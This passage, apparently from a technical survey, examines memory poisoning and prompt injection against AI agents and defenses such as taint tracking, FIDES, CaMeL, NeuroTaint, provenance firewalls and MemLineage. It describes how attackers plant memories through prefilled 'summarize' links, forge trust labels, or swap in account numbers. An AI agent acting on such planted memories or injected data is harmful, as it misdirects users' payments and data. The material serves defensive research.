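Rehberger was testing a product, as was Unit 42 when it planted a memory in an assistant built on Bedrock. Microsoft (2026) found businesses trying something similar on the public. Its security researchers examined links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, that tried to influence an assistant's memory. The companies included one that sold security products and others in fields such as health, finance and law.

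Many of the links were behind buttons that offered to summarize a page with AI. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page and remember the company favourably. Free tools exist for making these buttons, and their makers advertise them as a way to get more recommendations from AI.

This request reaches the assistant as the user's own message, unlike hidden text on a web page. A platform that recorded where each memory came from would probably list the user as the source, even though the user only clicked a button and may not have read the request.

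The 50 prompts in Microsoft's report are observed attempts by real companies to plant memories, but the successful planting it describes is Microsoft's own demonstration, which used a fictional website. The harm is hypothetical. In the report's main example, an invented finance director signs a contract worth millions with an invented supplier because of a planted recommendation. Microsoft adds that the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several previously reported behaviours in its own Copilot.

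Neither Rehberger nor Microsoft identifies a user who lost money or data because of a planted memory. This is only weak evidence that nobody has, because a biased recommendation looks like any other and the user may have clicked the button weeks earlier. Microsoft counted prompts and companies. To estimate the harm, someone would also have to count how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the request, and how many later answers changed as a result.

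## Taint tracking from programs to language models

The detectors that Xie and colleagues tried examine the text itself, and they missed most planted memories. Taint tracking instead follows where data came from, so it doesn't depend on wording. Software marks data from untrusted sources when it arrives, copies the mark to anything made from that data, and checks for the mark before a sensitive action. Programmers have used this method for decades, but it requires knowing which inputs each output came from, which is hard with a language model.

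### From a source to a sink

A baker might have an agent that reads email, browses the web and orders flour. Five terms describe how taint tracking would work in this agent:

- A source is a place where data enters, such as the tool that fetches web pages.
- A label records how far software should trust a piece of data. The simplest labels are "trusted" and "untrusted".
- Propagation copies labels from inputs to whatever the program makes from them.
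- A sink is an operation in which untrusted data could do harm, such as placing an order.
- Endorsement is a deliberate decision to raise the trust in a piece of data, for example after the baker phones the mill to confirm its new address.

The same method can protect secrets. The source might then be a file of passwords, and the sinks are the tools that send data out.

### The join rule

The baker writes, "Order 25 kilos of rye flour from the mill." The agent finds a web page that gives a new address for orders, and it writes an order using the baker's request and that address. The program must now label the order.

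Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, gave a general answer. Labels have an order, and any two labels have a join, which is the lowest label that is at least as high as both. Whatever a program makes from two inputs gets their join. Denning's examples concern secrecy, so a report based on a secret file and a public one is secret. For trust, "untrusted" is the higher label:

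$$\text{trusted} \sqcup \text{untrusted} = \text{untrusted}$$

The symbol $\sqcup$ stands for the join. A result is no more trusted than its least trusted input, so the order for flour is untrusted even though the baker's message was trusted. Xu and colleagues' limit on the authority of a summary follows the same logic.

Labels don't all have to be ranked against each other. In one of Denning's examples, labels are combinations of "medical", "financial" and "criminal", and a file based on a medical record and a financial one is labeled with both. Neither "medical" nor "financial" is higher than the other, but their combination is higher than either. A set of labels is called a lattice if every pair has a lowest label above both, called their join, and a highest label below both. For trust, a label could list everyone who might have influenced a text, so the label on an order based on the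 baker's message and the mill's page would list the baker and the mill.

Denning also showed that if every operation obeys the rules, so does any sequence of them. A program can therefore check each operation as it happens, without rechecking earlier ones.

The label on a container can be fixed or can change with the contents. If the baker's file of notes has a fixed "trusted" label, the program must not save the page's claim there. If the label can change, the program can save the claim, but the whole file becomes untrusted, including the baker's own notes. If each note has its own label, the program can save the claim as untrusted while the baker's notes stay trusted.

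### Explicit and implicit flows

Data can influence a result without being copied into it. This program has two lines:

```
note = page
if "closed" in page: supplier = "Hill Mill"
```

The first line copies the page into the note, which is an explicit flow. The second line contains an implicit flow. The programmer wrote the name "Hill Mill", so no text from the page ends up in `supplier`. But the page still determines who gets the order, so anyone who can add the word "closed" to it can change the baker's supplier.

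An implicit flow occurs even when the condition is false. If `supplier` still names the usual mill, anyone who can read it can infer that the page doesn't contain "closed". The program didn't assign anything in that case, so it had no operation at which to update a label.

Denning describes an early solution, Fenton's Data Mark Machine, which labeled the program's current position. When the program entered a branch, the machine joined the condition's label to the position's label and checked every assignment inside the branch against the result. Many later systems track only explicit flows, partly because tracking implicit ones restricts much of what a program can do.

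### Perl, TaintCheck and TaintDroid

The programming language Perl has a taint mode that marks all input from outside the program as tainted, including the contents of files. The program stops with an error if tainted data is about to reach a command shell or change a file. To endorse a value, the programmer matches it against a pattern, such as one that allows only letters, digits and a few punctuation marks, and uses the part that matched. Perl does not check whether the pattern is strict enough to make the value safe.

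Perl's taint mode does not track all untrusted data, and its documentation describes it as "intended to prevent stupid mistakes, not to remove the need for thought". A value loses its taint when the program uses it as a dictionary key, even though nobody has decided to trust it. By design, the result also stays untainted when a tainted value selects between two untainted ones, which is an implicit flow.

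*Dynamic Taint Analysis for Automatic Detection, Analysis, and Signature Generation of Exploits* (Newsome and Song, 2005) extended the method to programs whose source code isn't available. Its system, TaintCheck, has a part for each stage (Jana, *Taint tracking* lecture slides). TaintSeed marks untrusted input, TaintTracker propagates the marks, and TaintAssert checks sinks such as jump instructions, which determine what code runs next. TaintDroid (2010) applied taint tracking to smartphone privacy. It follows explicit flows of private data to detect when an app sends that data out.

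### Saving labels with the data

A running program can keep a label next to each value in its working memory. If it saves only the text, the label is gone. The baker's agent might hold the new address with the label "untrusted" and save this:

```
{"note": "The mill takes orders at a new address."}
```

As with the Porto note, nothing in the file shows that the claim came from a web page, even though no model has rewritten the text in this case. A program that trusts its own files will therefore trust the claim.

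*Improving Application Security with Data Flow Assertions* (Yip, Wang and colleagues, 2009) presents RESIN, a system that solved this problem for web applications. Programmers attach a policy to a piece of data, and RESIN carries the policy with the data as the program copies it. When the program writes to a file, RESIN saves the policy in the file's extended attributes, which hold information about the file separately from its contents. In a database, it adds a policy column for each column of data. It restores the policies when the program reads the data back.

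One example is HotCRP, a website for managing academic conferences. It could email users a password reminder and had a mode that displayed emails in the browser instead of sending them. Each feature made sense separately, but while that mode was on, anyone could request a reminder for another user and read that user's password on the screen. RESIN keeps a policy attached to the password and checks it wherever the password leaves the program, so the programmer doesn't have to think of every route. RESIN increased HotCRP's processor use by 33 percent.

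RESIN tracks policies for individual characters, so in a reminder email only the password itself has the password policy. When a program mixes data too thoroughly to track each character, RESIN has to merge the policies. By default it keeps them all, which suits a policy that marks data as less trusted, such as "supplied by a user". The result should keep a policy that marks data as trusted, such as "authentic", only if every input had it. Both choices follow the join rule because they give the result the trust of its least trusted input.

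Stored labels need protection too, because someone who can edit the policy column can remove a warning without changing the text. RESIN also saves each policy as a class name and field values, so loading a policy means rebuilding an object, which carries the risks of deserialization. A signature that covers both the text and its label would reveal changes to either.

Perl treats everything a program loads from a file as untrusted, so it needs no stored labels that could be lost or forged. But this approach would also mark the baker's own note, "Never order more than 50 kilos," as untrusted. The baker could endorse a web address by matching it against a pattern, but no pattern can determine whether a sentence expresses the baker's wishes. Restoring labels keeps the baker's notes distinguishable from a stranger's if every program that copies, exports or summarizes the notes also copies their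 labels. The two methods work well together if the program restores labels where it can and treats anything without one as untrusted.

### Why a model makes everything untrusted

RESIN can follow individual characters because ordinary programs mostly copy them. A language model writes new text, and any part of its context may influence any part of its output. Reading the output doesn't reveal which parts did. To be sure of missing nothing, the program has to join the labels of everything in the context:

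$$\ell(\text{output}) = \ell(x_1) \sqcup \ell(x_2) \sqcup \dots \sqcup \ell(x_n)$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_n$ are the pieces of the context and $\ell$ is the label of each. After the agent reads a single web page, everything the model writes in that session is untrusted, including its tool calls. Any note the agent then saves is untrusted too, and loading it makes the next session untrusted from the start. Before long, the baker would have to approve every order, even in sessions where the agent hadn't opened a web page.

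Researchers call this over-tainting or label creep. The labels are correct, since the page may have influenced the order, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that tracking labels is pointless once every piece of data has all of them.

Developers can slow label creep by dividing the work among several agents, so that one agent's reading doesn't affect the others. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated this with over 9,000 artificial tasks and no language model. Their labels marked sensitive data but followed the same join rule, and each agent kept any label it acquired, as an agent with persistent memory would. Labels spread less when there were more agents, when agents could pass data directly to each other, and when the sensitive tools were concentrated in a few agents. Even the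 ideal arrangement didn't prevent the spread, and some of the better ones had many more connections to monitor. The simulation counted the tool calls that introduced or ran under the higher label, not the tasks that failed, so the practical effect could be larger or smaller.

More precise propagation would also help. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method that finds the messages that influenced a reply, then regenerates the reply from those messages alone. The new reply can have a more trusted label because the model didn't receive the other messages. However, the full context still affects which messages the method selects, which is a small implicit flow. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests labels that estimate how much each input contributed, but a program would then need a threshold for how much a stranger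 may influence a payment.

The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) also describes a different approach, in which software hides untrusted data in variables so that the data never enters the main model's context. This reduces over-tainting and still guarantees that labels follow the data.

### How FIDES hides untrusted text

Costa and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a system of this kind called FIDES. The baker might ask the agent, "If the mill's latest email says the flour will be late, message the staff." FIDES could handle this as follows:

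1. It labels the baker's request as trusted. When the email tool returns a message, it labels each field separately. The time of arrival may be trusted, but the subject and body are not.
2. The body would make the main model's context untrusted, so FIDES stores it in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name.
3. The main model asks a second model, which has no tools, whether the email says the flour will be late. FIDES restricts the answer to yes or no and stores it in another variable.
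4. The main model opens the answer. The answer's label records that it is untrusted and also that it can only be yes or no.
5. The main model asks to message the staff. Before running the tool, FIDES checks the labels on the call and its arguments against a policy. The policy can allow a call that depends on an untrusted yes or no, and block one made after the model has opened the whole email.

The exception for yes-or-no answers is a form of endorsement. The email can affect whether the staff get a message, but it can't change the recipient or the tool, because one bit is too small to contain an instruction. The answer may still be false, and an email with false information could make the staff expect a delivery to be late when it will arrive on time.

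A policy can also set different rules for different arguments of a tool call. If the baker asks the agent to forward the mill's email to the staff, the policy can require a trusted recipient but allow an untrusted body. The agent passes the messaging tool the name of the variable that holds the email, and FIDES inserts the text without adding it to the main model's context.

The formal guarantee for secrets covers only explicit flows, so someone who sees which tools the agent calls may be able to infer something about the data behind its decisions. Costa and colleagues consider a stronger guarantee too restrictive because it would essentially forbid the agent from using any tool with publicly visible effects after it had read anything secret.

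### What FIDES stopped and what it cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. An ordinary agent without checks let 152 attacks succeed. FIDES let 21 succeed with its policy checks off and none with them on. Hidden variables alone didn't stop every attack, because the model could still open them and act on their contents.

The result of zero successful attacks depends on which actions the researchers counted as attacks. AgentDojo's automatic scoring found three successful attacks against FIDES with the checks on, but the researchers inspected these and removed them. The cases they removed in their tests included actions that the policy allowed, such as Slack messages without links, and attacks that changed a text without changing what the agent did. Such a change could matter a lot if the text were a note for a later session.

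The researchers marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, which also gave the labels an advantage that a developer wouldn't have. This tests the checks fairly, but it doesn't test whether developers would label the right fields.

This table shows the share of ordinary tasks that each agent completed when nobody was attacking it:

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
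|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84.3% |
| Ordinary, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 41.9% |
| FIDES, no checks | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 60.6% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50.0% |

With checks on, FIDES had a completion rate about 8 percentage points higher than an ordinary agent with the same kind of checks, but about 34 points lower than an unprotected agent, which is a large loss. Some of this loss came from GPT-4o's confusion over variable names. With o1, which reasons better, FIDES completed 68 percent of the travel tasks with the checks on. With the checks off, it was only 6.3 points behind the ordinary agent across all tasks. Both models are now old, so a current one would probably lose less.

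A better model can't recover all of the loss. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and FIDES blocks the resulting payment because the file is untrusted. FIDES is designed to do this, but asking an agent to pay a bill is a legitimate request. Someone has to endorse the bill, and asking the user every time can lead to what Costa and colleagues call confirmation fatigue. The test also left out the restricted yes-or-no answers, which the researchers considered unnecessary for most of the tasks.

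### CaMeL writes the plan first

FIDES lets the main model choose each step after the previous one. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, has the main model write the whole plan before the agent reads any untrusted data. If the baker asks the agent to put the next flour delivery in the calendar, the plan might be:

```
email = latest_email(sender="mill")
date = ask_reader("When will the flour arrive?", email)
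add_to_calendar("Flour delivery", date)
```

The main model writes this program from the baker's request alone. A second model without tools reads the email and returns the date. The email can change the date but can't add a fourth line to the program.

Willison had proposed this division between two models in 2023. It protects the control flow, meaning which steps the agent takes and in what order, but not the data. If the plan paid a bill to an account number from the email, an attacker could replace the number without changing the plan. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, explains how CaMeL closes this gap. The interpreter that runs the plan records the sources of each value and who may read it. Before each tool call, these records are checked against a policy that determines whether the call is allowed. The policy could therefore block any payment to an account number that came only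 from an email.

Papers differ on how much CaMeL reduces task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks with comparable task performance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the loss comparatively modest and expects it to shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. But in *AutoDojo*'s (2026) tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed about 63 percent of tasks without a defence and only about 28 percent with CaMeL. CaMeL lowered the success rate of a fixed set of attacks from about 50 percent to less than 1 percent.

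Losing more than half of the completed tasks is a large drop, although Gemini 2.5 Flash is a small and fairly old model. CaMeL probably suits users with predictable tasks much better than others. A baker who wants the same few jobs done every week can accept a plan written in advance, but such a plan would work badly for "Deal with whatever the mill has sent", because the steps depend on an email the agent hasn't read yet.

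### Looking for flows after the event

FIDES and CaMeL decide whether an action may happen. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, built a system called NeuroTaint that examines an agent's log afterwards. It starts from each sink and tests whether an earlier untrusted source reached it:

1. It compares the wording. Where it can, NeuroTaint adds a unique marker to text from a source, and finding the marker in a later tool call is near-certain evidence of a flow. It also looks for shared sequences of characters.
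2. It compares the meaning of the two texts, as a vector database does. It also compares short pieces of the source, because one planted sentence has little effect on the overall meaning of a long page.
3. If neither comparison finds a flow, it runs a counterfactual test. It replaces the source with neutral text, such as "No relevant information found", and asks a model whether the agent would still have made the same call. If not, the source probably influenced the decision.

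The third test covers implicit flows, in which no text from the source appears in the call. It relies on a model's prediction of what the agent would have done, so it can be wrong. To follow data across sessions, NeuroTaint saves labels with each stored memory and restores them later, much as RESIN did.

Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on TaintBench, a benchmark they made with 400 scenarios from 20 agent frameworks. In half of the scenarios, data flows from the source to the sink, and in the other half it doesn't. They report F1, which combines two measures. Precision $P$ is the share of flagged scenarios that really have a flow, and recall $R$ is the share of real flows that the detector flags:

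$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

F1 is high only if both are high. The last row of this table is a calculation for comparison:

| Detector | Real flows found, of 200 | False alarms, of 200 | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroTaint | 187 | 16 | 0.921 | 0.935 | 0.928 |
| FIDES | 108 | 106 | 0.505 | 0.540 | 0.522 |
| Flagging every scenario | 200 | 200 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.667 |

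FIDES scored lower on TaintBench than a detector that flags everything, which suggests that the benchmark measures something FIDES wasn't designed to do. Cai and colleagues built TaintBench around the flows that NeuroTaint targets, while FIDES is designed to enforce rules during a run. If an untrusted page could have influenced a report, FIDES treats the report as untrusted. TaintBench counts this as a false alarm if the page didn't actually influence the report, but a system that guarantees safety has to be this cautious.

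FIDES also flagged nothing on four of the 20 frameworks, so the version in the test may not have worked properly with them. Leaving those four out raises its F1 only to about 0.58. On InjecAgent, an existing benchmark that counts unsafe actions instead of flows, FIDES scored 0.993 and NeuroTaint scored 0.994.

The largest gap between NeuroTaint and FIDES relevant to memory was in flows between sessions or agents, where NeuroTaint found 28 of 30 and FIDES found 5. According to Cai and colleagues, FIDES had no record of the source once the first session ended. Saving FIDES's labels might close much of this gap without comparing meanings.

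NeuroTaint's most serious weakness is that it wrongly flagged all 14 scenarios where the source and the output cover similar topics but the output doesn't come from the source. Real agents often read a page on the same subject as the report they are writing, so false alarms could be much more common in practice than in TaintBench. Cai and colleagues also set a stricter similarity threshold for what they call safe-control policies, 0.95 instead of the usual 0.60. If the stricter threshold applied to the scenarios without a flow, it gave NeuroTaint an advantage that wouldn't exist in real use, where nobody knows beforehand which runs are harmless.

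A second check can remove many false alarms. When Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed the 203 scenarios NeuroTaint had flagged and judged which actions were unsafe, it dismissed all 16 false alarms, but also 8 real flows. Its instructions explained how to treat the benchmark's artificial test data, so the model might do less well on an ordinary log.

### Guarantees and estimates

If the labels are right, FIDES guarantees that the agent can't take an action the policy forbids, however an attacker words the text. NeuroTaint provides an estimate rather than a guarantee. Its F1 of 0.928 was measured on 400 scenarios and may not hold against an attacker who looks for the kinds of flow it misses. Ten of its 13 misses were flows it needed to recognize by meaning, mostly after the text had been rewritten several times. It also gives its result only after the agent has acted, so it can't stop an action such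 as a payment.

A taint-tracking guarantee becomes an estimate if the labels depend on a detector that can miss attacks. Costa and colleagues mention that a program could raise a document's label to "trusted" after a prompt-injection filter finds nothing wrong with it, but they advise care in relying on such filters. If a program relied on any one of the detectors that Xie and colleagues tried, it would label most planted memories as trusted. FIDES would still enforce its rules correctly, but the labels would be wrong, so the failure could go unnoticed.

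It makes sense to check sensitive actions before they run and to use audits to find mistakes in the labels. In ten TaintBench scenarios, the source was unlabelled or supposedly trusted. NeuroTaint found the flow in all ten, and FIDES found it in one. A developer who learned of such a flow could correct the label, and the check would then cover that source in every later run.

FIDES treats the system instructions and the user's messages as trusted by default. If an agent protected by FIDES loaded its memory into the system instructions, as Bedrock did, and gave it no separate label, a planted memory would be trusted from the start of the session, and the agent could act on it without breaking any rule.

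## Memory that records sources and limits what they can authorize

To avoid trusting a planted memory at the start of a session, an agent needs both memory that records each entry's source and a check that uses this record before a sensitive action.

Xu and colleagues base both on non-amplification, their rule that a summary may preserve information but must not raise its authority. Only a confirmation recorded by the platform can raise a claim's authority, and only for the same user, target (such as a bank account), class of risk and scope.

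### What the memory firewall records

Suppose a bookshop owner has an agent that orders stock and pays suppliers. The agent reads a web page about a distributor, Harbour Books, and saves a note. The Provenance-Preserving Memory Firewall, which Xu and colleagues built to enforce their principle, would store the note as a record with six fields:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Content | "Harbour Books takes payment to account 3310" |
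| Source | A web page |
| Trust level | External |
| Transformation history | Fetched, then summarized by a model |
| Risk labels | Payment |
| Derived from outside content | Yes |

The model writes only the note's content. The platform fills in the other fields from its own log, so adding "confirmed by the owner" to the content wouldn't change the note's trust level.

The trust levels, from lowest to highest, are unknown, external, trusted tool, user history, user-confirmed and system. A trusted tool's output gets the trust level of its least trusted input, so it is external if the tool has read a web page.

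Before each tool call, a gate compares the trust of the supporting memories with the risk $\rho$ of the call. It allows the call if

$$\min\{\text{trust}(m) : m \in S\} \succeq \text{required}(\rho)$$

where $S$ is the set of memories that support the call and $\succeq$ means "at least as high as". The required levels are:

| Type of action | Example | Lowest trust allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Searching for a book | External |
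| Navigation | Opening a saved workflow | User history |
| Outside effects, purchases, password changes | Paying an invoice | User-confirmed |

### A payment with two memories

The owner now asks the agent to pay this month's invoice from Harbour Books. The agent loads two notes:

- "Harbour Books takes payment to account 3310." This came from the web page.
- "Pay the window cleaner £30 a month, account 8852." The owner confirmed this, and the platform recorded the confirmation.

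The agent proposes paying £240 to account 3310. The firewall then works as follows:

1. It classifies the call as a purchase, which needs user-confirmed support.
2. It looks for the memories that support the call. If the agent cited a memory by its identifier, the firewall uses that one. Otherwise, it converts the account number to a standard form and looks for it in the records. It finds 3310 only in the record from the web page.
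3. That record is external, which is too low, so the firewall blocks the payment or asks the owner to confirm account 3310.

The window cleaner's note doesn't support the payment, because it concerns a different account. If the gate had used the highest trust of any loaded memory, it would have allowed the payment. Using the lowest would have blocked it, but would also have blocked the window cleaner's £30 whenever a note from the web was in the context.

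Matching can be uncertain, for example if a note contains only part of an account number. The firewall then counts every loaded memory as support and uses the lowest trust level among them, unless the platform has a confirmation for that exact account.

Xu and colleagues tested ten attacks in which the agent also had an unrelated confirmed memory. The firewall blocked all ten attacks and allowed all ten legitimate actions in the same test.

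### Zero unauthorized actions, under conditions

No unauthorized high-risk action got past the firewall in tests where the labels, confirmations and risk settings were intact. The largest set of attacks made from recorded agent runs had 629 cases, and none succeeded, which suggests a true success rate below about 0.5 percent for cases of this kind. The firewall also allowed all 97 legitimate actions in that set.

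An attack succeeded only if the agent took a high-risk action that the user hadn't authorized, and the firewall requires a recorded confirmation for every high-risk action, which makes the result of zero less surprising. The legitimate actions in the tests all came with a confirmation. The tests are therefore good evidence that the software applies its rule correctly however an attacker words the text, but weak evidence of how often real users would have recorded the confirmation they needed.

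The records and the gate both matter. Without a gate, 96.7 percent of synthetic attacks succeeded with memories from Qwen2.5-3B and 100 percent with memories from Llama 3 8B, even though the memories described their sources in words. A gate without reliable records stopped every attack but also blocked every legitimate action in those sets. Asking a model to infer the source from a memory's text also failed. A strict version blocked all the legitimate actions, and a permissive one let 98.4 percent of attacks through.

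The researchers then damaged some of the labels:

| Damage | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% |
| 10% of confirmations forged | 8.8% | 100% |
| 10% of risk labels lowered | 11.2% | 100% |
| 10% of sources changed to user history | 0% | 100% |
| 20% of provenance missing | 0% | 81.4% |
| 20% of confirmations missing | 0% | 78.4% |

Missing labels cause inconvenience, because the firewall treats a memory without one as unknown. Forged labels are more dangerous because the firewall has no second defence behind them, so the attack success rate rose to roughly the share of labels that were forged or lowered. An attacker who could forge only one label would presumably choose the payment's label, so 8.8 percent isn't an estimate of the risk from a break-in. Changing source labels to user history made no difference because high-risk actions need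 confirmation anyway.

Legitimate actions can also fail if the agent doesn't load the right memory. When storage held 20 distracting notes and the agent loaded ten memories, the firewall allowed 79.4 percent of legitimate actions. Loading 20 memories raised this to 99 percent.

### When the software mislabels a summary

Agent software can attach the wrong label even when no one has compromised it. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In every one, the software inserted the model's summary as a user message. A program that trusts user messages would also trust whatever the summary had copied from a web page.

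The researchers tested this with Progent, a system that turns the user's latest request into a list of permitted actions. They had it make a new list for each request so that the agent could do more than one task. In one test, the user had named the account for the rent, and a planted notice gave a different one as plain information. After compaction, the list permitted a payment to the notice's account in 91 percent of cases with one policy-writing model and 59 percent with another. The list never permitted that payment when Progent received the user's own words.

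The strongest summarizing models usually flagged planted instructions, but they rarely flagged planted data, which looks like any other record. Filters that read only a memory's text have the same problem, and Fei and colleagues prove a general limit for any authorizer that has only the text:

$$p_L - p_A \leq \text{TV}(P_L, P_A)$$

$p_L$ is the chance that the authorizer accepts the account number in a legitimate record, and $p_A$ is the chance that it accepts the one in an attacker's record. The right side measures how different the two kinds of text are, from 0 for identical to 1 for always distinguishable. When it is 0, the authorizer accepts both equally often, however good the summarizer or model is.

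The solution still gives the agent the summary, but it gives the authorizer only the user's messages, which the software authenticates on arrival and copies word for word across each compaction. The authorizer permits nothing unless it receives all of these messages in order, because an attacker who removed the message "Cancel that payment" could otherwise revive the payment. In 40 attacked runs with this system, the agent completed none of the attacker's actions.

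The system can't help if the owner writes, "Pay the account on the invoice," because the account number then comes from a document. The program has to authenticate the document's source to tell a real invoice from a forged one.

### Why a signature isn't enough

Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *Memlineage*, published in May 2026, use cryptography to protect the labels and also track how one memory leads to another. Their system has four main parts:

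- Signatures: whoever writes an entry, such as the user, the agent or a tool, signs it. The signature covers the text, its trust label and the list of entries it came from, so changing any of these makes the signature invalid.
- An append-only log: the program records a fingerprint of each entry. A deletion adds a new record and leaves the old fingerprint in place, so nobody can quietly rewrite the history.
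- A graph of derivations: each new entry has links to the entries that were in the model's context when the agent wrote it. A link's weight, from 0 to 1, estimates how much the older entry influenced the new one.
- A gate: before a sensitive action, the program checks the labels of the memories that the call's arguments rely on.

As in LangGrinch, a signature alone wouldn't help. The bookshop's agent did write the note about account 3310, so the note's signature would be valid even though the false number came from a web page.

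In one of Ouyang and Hou's tests, an agent summarized an outside document in one session and loaded only the summary in the next. With signatures alone, the summary appeared trusted and the agent sent the attacker's email. MemLineage kept the summary's link to the document, so it blocked the email.

### How the trail can get lost

MemLineage gives an entry $c$ the worst label among its parents, ignoring links with a weight at or below a threshold $\tau$:

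$$\text{label}(c) = \max\{\text{label}(p) : w(p,c) > \tau\}$$

Labels run from 0 (trusted) to 3 (external, least trusted). If no link is above the threshold, the program treats the entry as trusted.

The simplest option gives every link a weight of 1. This doesn't lose a recorded link, but it leads to label creep. Alternatively, a second model can judge how much each parent influenced the entry. Its scores may fall as the agent rewrites the text again and again. Ouyang and Hou simulated this with a first link of 0.9 and each later link at 0.7 times the one before:

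| Link | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.900 | 0.630 | 0.441 | 0.309 | 0.216 |

The weight of the fifth link is

$$w_5 = 0.9 \times 0.7^4 = 0.9 \times 0.2401 \approx 0.216$$

With a threshold of 0.30, the "untrusted" label passes through the first four links and stops at the fifth. The fifth note then counts as trusted, even though it descends from the attacker's page. A higher threshold gives weaker protection, because more links fall below it and are ignored. With a threshold of 0.20, the label would pass through the fifth link but stop at a sixth, which would have a weight of about 0.151.

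The example shows that the default is risky. These weights came from a script, though, so it doesn't show how quickly a real model's scores would fall. Treating an entry without a strong link as untrusted would be safer, but it would block more legitimate actions.

In *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, Louck (2026) objects to relying on such a trail at all, because an attacker can disguise a source through the agent's own summary, through a trusted tool that repeats outside text, or through several planted notes that seem to confirm each other. Louck's system records the origin of each entry when it is written and treats everything derived from an untrusted entry as untrusted, with no threshold. An exhaustive check of a small model of the system, with three memory slots and at most two sessions, found no way around this rule. Like the firewall's guarantee, this one assumes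 that the first label is correct.

### How MemLineage was tested

The main test had three scripted attacks, all of which succeeded without a defence. Signatures alone stopped only the attack whose entries came from an unregistered writer, while MemLineage stopped all three. Each attack was a fixed sequence of steps that didn't adapt to the defence, and the main test didn't use a live model. The reported attack success rate of zero therefore means that the software handled three prepared cases correctly.

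Ouyang and Hou also looked for attacks that would still succeed. An attack worked if the agent saved a note without recording its untrusted parent, or if the link to the parent had a weight of 0.20, below the threshold of 0.30. Stricter settings blocked both. However, refusing every sensitive action based on a memory without a recorded parent also blocked one of four harmless workflows, the one in which the user had directly saved an instruction to send an email.

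In tests with live models, GPT-5.3-Codex took the attacker's action in 5 of 20 trials without a defence and in none with MemLineage. GPT-5.4-mini took it in 2 of 10 trials without a defence and in none with MemLineage. With so few trials, the true rates under MemLineage could be as high as 16 percent for GPT-5.3-Codex and 28 percent for GPT-5.4-mini.

In six banking cases from AgentDojo, the attack succeeded in one without a defence and in all six when the researchers set the agent to trust tool results. It never succeeded with MemLineage. But in the second version of the test, the agent finished only two of the six user tasks when MemLineage just blocked the payment, and four when its gate could replace the attacker's account number with the one on the genuine bill. The benchmark identified the genuine bill for the gate, but a real product would have to get that information from a reliable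 source, such as the bank.

### Comparing or removing memories

*A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares memories with each other instead of relying on their sources. The system loads several related memories and has a model work out what each one would lead the agent to do. It discards any memory whose reasoning differs too much from the others. It saves the rejected reasoning in a separate store of lessons, which the agent consults before it acts, so that the agent is less likely to treat a past mistake as an example to follow.

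This approach works on memories that have already lost their sources, and it can catch a false fact that a gate would ignore. The paper's headline figure, a reduction in attack success of more than 95 percent, applies to an early stage of the attack. For one agent that handled health records, success fell from 100 to 2.1 percent when measured at retrieval, but only to 36.2 percent when measured by the final result. Across eight setups, the final rate with the defence ranged from 6.4 to 42.9 percent. In one setup, loading eight memories instead of four lowered the final rate from 36.2 to 4.3 percent, probably because the planted memory was more clearly outnumbered.

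Wei and colleagues assume that most stored memories are harmless. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) describes an attack that breaks this assumption by adding consistent forged entries until they form the majority. The majority can also be wrong without an attacker. If Harbour Books really changes banks, the one correct note will conflict with a year of older ones. Checking whether memories agree can help flag problems, but agreement is a poor reason to approve a payment.

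The bluntest defence is to stop loading memories. In Ouyang and Hou's simplified version, this stopped all three attacks but also broke all four harmless workflows, while MemLineage kept all four working. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) notes that attack success rates alone can't show this kind of loss.

Quarantine is a compromise that keeps suspicious entries in storage but out of the context until someone has reviewed them. The program still has to decide which entries are suspicious, and withholding a whole entry often removes too much. If a note contains both the false account number and the distributor's opening hours, the agent loses access to both. *SAFE-Mem* (2026) cites work by Cerruti and colleagues in which withholding whole records reduced authorized use by up to 40 percentage points.

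### Confirmation fatigue

Systems that check sources sometimes have to ask the user for confirmation. Xu and colleagues found that 50 test cases in which an action lacked support each needed one confirmation, while 200 that were low-risk or already confirmed needed none. The researchers didn't measure what happens over months of use. An owner who has approved thirty correct payments may barely look at the next one, and if it names the wrong account, the firewall would still have a genuine confirmation for it.

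Instead of asking the user to approve an action, Louck's system can sometimes accept two independent trusted sources, such as a company's supplier register and its bank. Two copies of the same web page don't count. When the user does approve an action, the approval covers one tool, one value and one amount, and works only once. This prevents an attacker from changing the account after the user has approved a payment, but it also means the system has to ask the user more often.

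*ClawMMU* (Hu, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026) proposes standing permissions for routine actions such as paying the monthly rent. These apply only if no untrusted content has entered the context in which the agent proposes the payment. The design, which nobody has implemented yet, also treats everything the model writes as untrusted until the owner approves it. An agent that reads many web pages and writes many notes could therefore still have to ask the owner for approval often.

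The wording of the question matters too. The owner may quickly say yes to "Allow payment?" but has a reason to check if the question is "Pay £240 to account 3310? This account number comes from a web page, and you have never paid this account before."

### False facts that trigger no check

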